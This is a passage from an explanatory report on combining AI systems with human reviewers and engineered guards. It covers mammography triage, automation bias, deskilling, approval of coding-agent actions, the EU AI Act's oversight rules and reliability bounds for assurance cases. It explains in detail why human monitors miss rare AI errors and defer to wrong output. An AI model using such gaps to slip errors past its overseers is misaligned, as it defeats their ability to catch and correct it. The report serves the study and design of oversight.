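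### How much work the AI saves is partly a choice

Screening software scores each scan, and somebody has to choose the score at which a scan gets one reader instead of two. If every scan would otherwise have two readers, giving a share *s* of scans only one reader saves *s*/2 of the readings. MASAI saved 44% of readings, so about 88% of its scans had a single reader. With a stricter threshold that sent only 60% of scans to one reader, the same software would have saved 30%.

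In PRAIM, the developers set the threshold so that the software would tag about 60% of scans as normal, and in use it tagged 56.7%. Radiologists still read those scans, though they spent less time on them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving them unread would have cut the workload by 56.7%, because that was the share the software tagged.

In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. If radiologists had not read the scans with this tag, the programme would have missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers and avoided about a sixth of its recalls. A programme short of radiologists might accept that. But radiologists may have missed other cancers in these scans because the tag made them less attentive. They found cancers in such scans nearly twice as often when none of them used the AI software (25 in about 107,000, compared with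 20 in about 155,000). The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so this difference could also be chance.

Researchers have no common way of choosing a threshold. Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Three set the threshold so that the AI cleared as many healthy women as a human reader did. Four used the vendor's setting or one built into the model. Two picked the threshold that worked best on the same scans they then used to measure accuracy, which overstates the AI's accuracy. On average, the AI caught 73% of cancers and cleared 92% of healthy women.

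The two radiologists in MASAI's standard arm caught about the same share of cancers as the AI but cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but based on these figures, the AI alone would raise about five times as many false alarms, roughly 76 per 1,000 healthy women instead of 15. This gap helps explain why none of the studies in the review proposed AI as the only reader.

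A hospital also can't assume that the software will sort its own patients as well as it sorted someone else's. One measure of accuracy, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that the software scores a random scan with cancer higher than a random scan without it. The average across 14 studies was 89%, but Ciurescu and colleagues calculate that the figure in a new programme could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. At the lower end, if the threshold sent 88% of scans to a single reader, many more cancers would be among them.

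### What the screening studies compare

Each of these studies compares one whole way of working with another. In MASAI, the AI sorted scans by how many radiologists should read them and also helped the radiologists read them. With both changes, radiologists found more cancers with less reading, but the trial doesn't show how much each change contributed. Measuring that would require more groups, such as one in which the AI sorted the scans but gave no other help.

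The comparison also depends on how many people read each scan before AI was introduced. Korea's national programme uses one reader per scan, and in the AI-STREAM study its radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that this gain and MASAI's 29% measure different things, because the Korean radiologists had no second reader to begin with. They advise programmes to look at the study whose reading system matches their own.

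None of these results shows that the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own in the best possible way. MASAI had no group in which the AI read every scan alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 93% to 104%), and one radiologist with the AI found 104% as many. By that measure, adding a radiologist to the AI detected about six more cancers for every hundred that two radiologists would find.

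The studies also do not show how the arrangement will work after several years. Eisemann and colleagues collected their data while radiologists were still getting used to the software, and they expect that radiologists may work with it differently as it becomes familiar.

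## Can a person supervise a system that is usually right?

The radiologists in the screening studies still read most scans themselves. In many other systems, the machine does the work while a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why that job is harder than it looks.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly abnormal situations. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong, but has had less practice than someone who controls the plant by hand every day. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from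 their own corrections. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that.

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the controller makes decisions faster and uses more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

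Her argument combines three problems: people stop paying attention when errors are rare, they accept wrong output, and their skills fade. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### One error in a thousand

Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 outputs and a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day. She encounters about one error a week, or 50 in a 250-day working year. If she approved everything without reading it, she would be right 99.9% of the time and would let no errors through on most days.

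Bainbridge cites research by Mackworth (1950) showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She thought an automatic alarm had to do this watching, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve it, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

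The reviewer has to respond to every output, so her job is more active than watching a dial, but people also miss rare items more often in active searches. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a target among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Errors in the outputs she reviews are ten times rarer, at one in 1,000.

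Rare errors also make it hard for her employer to find out how many she misses. In a month of 20 working days, she will see about four. Even if she catches all four, her true miss rate could be as high as 53%, since a reviewer with that miss rate would still have a 5% chance of catching four in a row. If she catches 40 errors in a year, she may have missed another 10 or none at all. To find out which, a second person would have to recheck about 5,000 approved outputs for each missed error they could expect to find.

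### When the machine's advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that the ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

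| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the advice was wrong. Sánchez warns against expecting effects this large in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions, made them wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and had no patients at risk.

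An experiment with a commercial product found a smaller effect, mainly among beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Ten of the scans had a false mark. Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot. With the AI, they were certain in 7. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 readings both with and without the AI.

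The beginners also gained the most from the AI, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that withheld the software from them to prevent automation bias would lose the software's largest benefit.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

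The rate of joint failures depends on how often the checker misses the model's errors, and these figures suggest that seeing the AI's output can change that. Working alone, the readers missed about 29% of the cases the AI missed. When they could see the AI's output, they missed about 61%, so about twice as many of the AI's misses would get through as a designer would predict from the first figure. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, a test of a human checker should include the AI's output as it will appear in use.

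People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Checking a long legal summary, for example, may take as long as writing one.

### Does working with AI wear away skill?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopies with software that marks possible growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points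 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The change could also have altered the mix of patients.

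The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. She also points out that the study has no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal, and busier ones may have hurried it.

Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill, especially for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the problem was attention more than ability, and might go away once they stopped using AI.

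A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

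The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, which suggests that the doctors were missing mostly smaller growths. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a similar decline. It was also too small to rule out a moderate decline, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

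If AI does make unassisted work worse, trials may exaggerate its benefit. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI switched on, which is higher than the 22.4% without it in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think a decline in unassisted performance may explain part of the gain in earlier trials. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

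### Approving what an agent does

A coding agent typically asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of these requests, according to the company's March 2026 post on the agent's "auto mode". Most of the requests may be harmless, so this figure does not prove that users approve carelessly. To find out whether they do, Anthropic would need to know how often users approve harmful requests.

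Many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. So they were still supervising, but had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent, which Bainbridge thought people do poorly. The interruption rate reflects only the problems that users noticed, and a user who looks away while the agent works may notice few.

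### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

One remedy is to have the person answer before seeing the AI's answer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in the MASAI screening trial read each scan without the AI's marks and then with them. The trial went well, but it did not compare this order with any other. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Correct opinions raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect ones lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). These losses are much smaller than those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because people had already committed to an answer, though the tasks also differed.

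Answering before seeing the AI's output takes time. In the aneurysm study, radiologists who looked at the AI's marks first needed 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Much of that saving would disappear if they had to read the scan unaided beforehand. For a reviewer of an agent's code, answering first could mean writing the program herself.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how many a reviewer misses. If her employer adds one a day, she sees six errors a week instead of one, and a year gives 250 results, enough to estimate a miss rate of 20% to within about 5 points. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. An employer can reduce that problem by telling reviewers that some errors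 are planted and showing them afterwards which ones they missed. The results will still mislead if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones, as they were for checker S. Copies of the model's past mistakes are better than invented errors, although they include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

Selective review makes errors more common in what the reviewer reads. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong, and software picks out the 10% most likely to be wrong, which contain 80% of the errors. The reviewer does a tenth of the work, and one in 125 of the outputs she reads is wrong. But she never sees the other fifth of the errors. If she misses half of the errors when she reads everything and 30% when she reads the selection, the share that gets through falls from 50% to 44%. If she misses 30% either way, it rises from 30% to 44%. So selective review catches more errors only if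 her attention improves enough to make up for those the software leaves out, though the time saved may justify missing some. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may also unconsciously shift their threshold when software gives them a list with a higher proportion of cancers.

Shorter shifts are a sensible precaution, but the half-hour limit is based on people watching displays and may not suit someone reading documents. The study of mammogram readers found that their accuracy fell during the morning, but it does not show how long a break should be.

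Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skill by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted simulator training to teach general strategies. The colonoscopy results raise a doubt about relying on regular manual work. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than most employers would allow, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the cause was lower motivation, practice alone would not have helped much. Telling doctors their unassisted detection rate might have helped more, but the study did not test that.

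Teaching people about AI's weaknesses does not reliably protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given language-model advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. The course did not eliminate the harm, but it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Professional experience may protect people better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which those with more training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, a very large effect from a very small sample.

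### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

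These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Critics argue that rules like this assume an ability people often lack. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight they require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe. He wants agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. The trial of trained physicians supports his criticism, since knowing about automation bias did not make them immune to it. The rule about two people also gives less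 protection if both see the system's proposed match before they judge, because the same wrong suggestion can mislead them both.

Defenders can reply that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. A named person can also explain a decision to whoever it harmed and answer for it. Sánchez reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. He cites Sokol, who writes on professional ethics and recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, with a better reason than "the AI said so". A hospital could also use these records to see how often its doctors and software disagree. Accountability may also improve error checking. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiology society, that people who feel responsible for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias.

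Responsibility can also make people more likely to defer to the system. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the legal risk if the finding turned out to be right. A reviewer who can't catch most of the system's errors will still be blamed for them. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a company that relies on human review for safety has to measure what share its reviewers catch.

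## What can be claimed about the safety of the whole system?

A company that has measured its learned components, guards and reviewers separately still has to show that the system they form is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers do this with an *assurance case*, a structured argument supported by evidence. It often includes a limit on failures, such as no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, and they need evidence that the system meets it.

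### How many tests would it take?

The most direct evidence is a long run of random tests without a failure. A system that fails on a fraction *p* of demands passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, a team must run enough tests that any system with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. That takes about 3/*p* tests, or 4.6/*p* for 99% confidence.

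| Claimed failure probability on demand | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. If the team fixes the fault, it has a new program, and strictly the count starts again. The same applies whenever a company retrains a learned component.

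Commercial aircraft need the reliability in the bottom row. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that none is expected in the combined life of all aircraft of that type. Aircraft of a modern type make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes in total, so the limit is around one failure in a billion hours. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *n*. To collect even this weak evidence for a billion hours, one aircraft would have to fly for about 115,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would have to fly for more than a century.

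Cars have a similar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Even if Waymo's 170 million driverless miles had involved no deaths, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about 18 per billion, so it could still be worse than the average for human drivers.

These counts also assume that the team draws test cases at random from the conditions of actual use and judges every result correctly, and that those conditions stay the same afterwards. Tests on a track with too few rainy nights would be misleading however many miles the cars drove.

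Airliners do get approved, because their makers don't rely on testing alone. They also examine the design and construction until they have good reason to believe the software has few faults or none. If they are 95% confident that it has none, testing only has to address the 5% chance that it has some. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours without failure then make another 10*n* hours without failure likely. A manufacturer could test for 10,000 hours to support 100,000 hours of flying in the first year, then use that year's record to support the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early passengers to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but answer that the risk is tolerable from the start if the manufacturer had good grounds for its initial confidence.

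A strong claim that software is safe has to be based on an understanding of how the software works. Nobody can yet understand a large neural network in this way, so a strong safety claim about a system that contains one has to be based mostly on the system's other parts.

### A complex part and a simple one

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Its probability of failing on demand had to be no higher than one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

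An assessor can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two such systems, because an event that is hard for one may also be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by using a different kind of probability for the simple system. *pA* is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, while *pB* is the probability that the simple channel, B, is not *perfect*. A perfect channel never fails.

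Their argument has three steps:

1. The whole system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fail and that B be imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how an imperfect B would behave, so assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect from the day its engineers finish it, and the answer is the same for every demand. If *pA* and *pB* are known, A's failure on one demand does not change the probability that B is imperfect.

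The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

*P(system fails)* ≤ *pA* × *pB*.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

The bound depends on the 1% being the chance that B has any fault at all. If B instead failed on 1% of demands, those could include every demand on which A fails, and the system would then fail on one demand in 1,000, a hundred times the product. The bound assumes that B, if it has a fault, fails whenever A does, so it doesn't require their failures to be independent.

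An example with 100 power stations shows what the result means. Each station has a version of A that fails on one demand in 1,000. At 99 of them B is perfect, so the reactor always shuts down when it should. At the other one B is useless, so shutdown fails on one demand in 1,000. The average failure probability is one in 100,000. No station has that probability, but an assessor uses it because nobody knows which kind of station is being assessed.

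A two-channel system is much harder to assess when both channels have faults than when one may be perfect. Engineers seeking a licence for a real protection system multiplied the failure probabilities they claimed for its two channels, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², to get the 10⁻⁶ they needed. They hoped that their cautious figures for each channel would make up for any shared failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, worked out what evidence would support such a claim, assuming that the weaker channel was ten times better than the engineers had claimed. Even then, an assessor who is 90% sure that the channels are at least as good as independent ones would need to see 43,667 demands without a system failure. An assessor who is 99% sure would need only 1,055. The main difficulty is therefore justifying high confidence about joint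 failure, which an assessor does not have to do when one channel may be perfect.

### When the doubts are linked

In practice an assessor has to estimate *pA* and *pB*, and a reason to doubt one estimate may also be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the project understood its requirements well or badly. If it understood them well, *pA* is 0.0001 and *pB* is 0.001. If it understood them badly, they are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the original bound.

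*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule that doesn't require estimating how the doubts are linked. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that *pA* is below 10⁻³ and 95% confident that *pB* is below 10⁻² can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵. However the doubts are linked, the chance that at least one of the two claims is wrong can't exceed 5% + 5%.

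About 3,000 failure-free tests of A would support the first of these claims. Combined with strong evidence about B, these tests would be equivalent to about 230,000 failure-free tests of the whole system. But the rule doesn't give a single failure probability, because it doesn't specify how likely the system is to fail if one of the estimates is wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby's own solution is to add an allowance, *C*, for causes that would defeat both channels:

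*P(system fails)* ≤ *C* + *pA* × *pB*.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. The total in the example becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting the chance that B is imperfect from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ would lower the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the team would do better to look for shared requirements and sensors.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 shows how a shared mistake can defeat a working guard. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers had generated the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but another computer blocked its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, and it wrongly classed the faulty one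 as working. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

### What counts as perfect?

Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience estimating *pB*. The evidence would include a very simple design, a machine-checked proof that the channel meets its specification, and good reasons to think the specification is right. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. A single failure or fault found at this stage invalidates the claim, and the engineers have to replace the channel.

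Failure-free tests help less than one might expect. A channel that fails once in a billion demands will almost certainly pass a million tests, just as a perfect one would. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that in the worst case even an infinite number of successful tests would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore ask only that B be *quasi-perfect*, with a failure probability below some tiny value *ε*. If *pB* is now the chance that B falls short of this, the bound becomes

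*ε*(1 − *pB*) + *pA* × *pB*.

With *ε* at one in a million, the figure in the example rises slightly, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Accepting this increase lets the assessor make better use of test results.

A learned B doesn't meet either standard. The National Academies report finds that learned components have significant error rates, partly because of their statistical nature. Once B is known to make errors, *pB* is 1 and the bound is *pA*, as if B were not there. A learned guard may still prevent many accidents, but to claim that benefit, the team has to measure how often it misses A's errors.

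It is easier to accommodate a learned component as channel A, because the bound uses only that channel's probability of failure on demand. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support claims that this probability is as low as about 10⁻⁴. But the figure holds only while the demands resemble the tests, so a car company can't apply a figure from tests on dry roads to driving in snow.

### When B acts and should not

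The bound covers only failures to act. Like any second checker, B also adds false alarms, which have far more opportunities to occur. A reactor might need its protection system twice a year, but a guard that checks its sensors ten times a second has more than 300 million chances a year to intervene wrongly.

On an American Airlines flight in May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers of a monitor had considered that rate physically implausible, so the monitor treated the reading as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset.

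The monitor did not fail by Littlewood and Rushby's definition, because it did what its designers had specified. A proof that it met its specification would not have helped the pilots. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in requiring a perfect monitor if the condition it checks is a poor sign of the danger. They recommend weighing the harm from each kind of failure in the assurance case. A modest claim about the monitor is enough for a false fuel warning, which only sends the crew to a checklist, but a reset that blanks the displays needs a much stronger claim. They think a different design would have been better on that aircraft.

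### Trust the surroundings or study the learned part?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to argue that a system with learned parts is safe. In the *dependability* perspective, engineers trust the learned part as little as possible and assure what surrounds it. In the *trustworthiness* perspective, they train, restrict, analyse and test the learned part until they can make claims about its behaviour.

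The dependability perspective is modelled on nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system corrects it when conditions drift too far, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the correction fails. Engineers build all three with care, but only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety.

Suppose conditions drift too far ten times a year, the limitation system corrects nine of these drifts, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 100,000. The plant then shuts down about once a year and has a dangerous failure about once in 100,000 years. If the limitation system never worked, the plant would shut down ten times a year and have a dangerous failure about once in 10,000 years. A sceptical assessor can use the 10,000-year figure and ignore the limitation system. The operator still wants that system because emergency shutdowns are expensive.

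The main advantage of this approach is that the part needing the most demanding evidence is small enough for people to understand. A company could replace the limitation system with a learned one without changing the sceptical assessor's figure, provided the new part could not interfere with the shutdown system or cause extra demands on it. Engineers have also used the method for years to build critical systems around bought-in software of uncertain quality.

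The best argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that many dangers have no simple guard. Conventional software can detect a solid object in front of a car, but it can't recognize that a police officer is waving the car into another lane. In such cases, evidence about the learned part may be the only evidence. Even where a guard exists, Littlewood and Rushby's bound depends on *pA*. A team that knew nothing about its learned part would have to set *pA* to 1, and with a 1% chance that B is imperfect, it could claim only a bound of 10⁻² for the whole system.

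The National Academies report describes what good evidence about the learned part would require. Developers would divide the operational design domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. Good results on common scenarios then couldn't hide poor results on rare ones. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test data, so that the people who train the component don't also decide what counts as a fair test.

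The report also recommends that each learned component give *calibrated* estimates of its uncertainty. If software predicts with 99% probability that a pedestrian will go to one of three places, predictions like that should be right 99% of the time. The rest of the system can then respond sensibly when a component is uncertain. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead could slow down and turn up its headlights.

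Such evidence has limits that more work may not remove. Developers can test a detector for unfamiliar objects only on objects they have thought of, and the report acknowledges that nobody can check before deployment whether those objects represent the ones the system will meet. On a well-known test of resistance to deliberately altered images, the best accuracy was not much above 70%. The report concludes that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems.

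Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective but see the two perspectives as ends of a range. An assurance case can rely more or less on the learned part, depending on what the test results support. If 3,000 representative tests support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻³ and the system needs 10⁻⁶, guards have to provide the remaining factor of 1,000. If they can't, the company can claim only 10⁻³ and may have to restrict what the system does. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise work that describes a risk as existential but then relies on testing and on *red teams*, people who try to make a system misbehave. For existential risks, they suggest a failure rate as low as 10⁻¹².

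### How standards divide the burden

Aircraft guidelines already allow a highly assured monitor to compensate for a less assured main channel. Littlewood and Rushby cite one suggesting that a function requiring Level A, the highest level of assurance, can combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. Newer documents apply similar ideas to learned components.

| Document | Status | What it asks of guards | What it asks of learned parts |
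|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Industry standard, 2017 edition for unmanned aircraft | Check the complex part during operation and step in when a check fails | Less, because the guard carries the main safety claim |
| European and US aviation guidance on machine learning | Concept papers and roadmaps | An independently designed monitor and hard limits | Evidence about how developers trained and verified them |
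| Joint SAE–EUROCAE standard for aircraft | In development | An independently designed monitor | A documented process with independent verification |
| UL 4600 | Published standard for autonomous products, third edition 2023 | Evidence for every safety claim that depends on them | The same, plus monitoring in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification for road vehicles, 2024 | Design measures that contain the learned part's errors | Safety requirements and evidence about training data |
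| National Academies report | Advice, 2025 | Protection against errors that learned parts will make | Calibrated uncertainty and verified accuracy in every scenario |

The information on the status of the aviation documents comes from Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company makes GURU, the simulation system with hand-written checks. By their own account, the documents include a proposed rule, a policy memorandum, concept papers and an unfinished standard, and do not form one certification regime. Their summary therefore goes too far in claiming that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". They have better support for arguing that the documents all point towards an independent check on the learned part, explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs, a documented development process and a person who can override the system. Being able to override the system helps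 only if the person notices when to do so.

The aviation documents lean towards the dependability perspective, while the National Academies report calls for much more from the learned part itself. UL 4600 works with either view because it requires a company to argue that its own design is safe. The argument for a geofenced drone could depend almost entirely on its guard, while the argument for a city taxi would need a lot of evidence about perception.

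UL 4600 also has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in an assurance case still hold once the product is in use. For example, a company might claim that its cars stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case is probably wrong, and the company can find that out before a car hits anyone.

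## How can a team choose a division of work and test it?

A team has to choose a design before safety performance indicators can show whether it still works. Suppose a pharmacy wants a language model to draft the directions on its labels, as in MEDIC. The pharmacy handles 100,000 prescriptions a month, and its pharmacists have 200 hours (12,000 minutes) a month to check and type directions. All figures about this pharmacy are invented.

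### Harms, types of case and exact rules

The team starts by considering the harm each error could do. A tenfold overdose on a child's label could put the child in hospital, while the wrong time of day for an adult's tablet usually does much less harm. A false alarm delays a medicine and takes up a pharmacist's time. To compare these harms, the team decides how much of a pharmacist's time it would spend to prevent each one, up to 500 minutes for a wrong label on a child's medicine and up to 100 minutes for any other wrong label. If the doctor chose the wrong drug, the model will copy the mistake, so catching it requires a separate check.

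The team then sorts prescriptions into types that are likely to have different model error rates, and identifies what it could write as an exact rule for each type.

| Type of prescription | Number a month | Wrong drafts | Possible exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets at a fixed dose | 90,000 | 180 (0.2%) | Strength and route match the drug database |
| Liquid medicines for children | 8,000 | 200 (2.5%) | Dose suits the child's weight |
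| Doses that change over time | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | Almost none |

For a child's liquid medicine, code can take the weight from the patient's record, multiply it by the database's range of doses per kilogram, and check that the drafted dose falls within the resulting range. The rule for tablets catches few errors, because most wrong drafts have the right strength but the wrong timing. Doses that change over time are even harder to check, because some schedules go down, some go up, and some depend on how the patient feels.

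### A choice that joint failures reverse

For children's liquids, the team considers two guards. One is the weight rule, and the other is a second language model that compares each draft with the doctor's text. The team tries both on a month of drafts:

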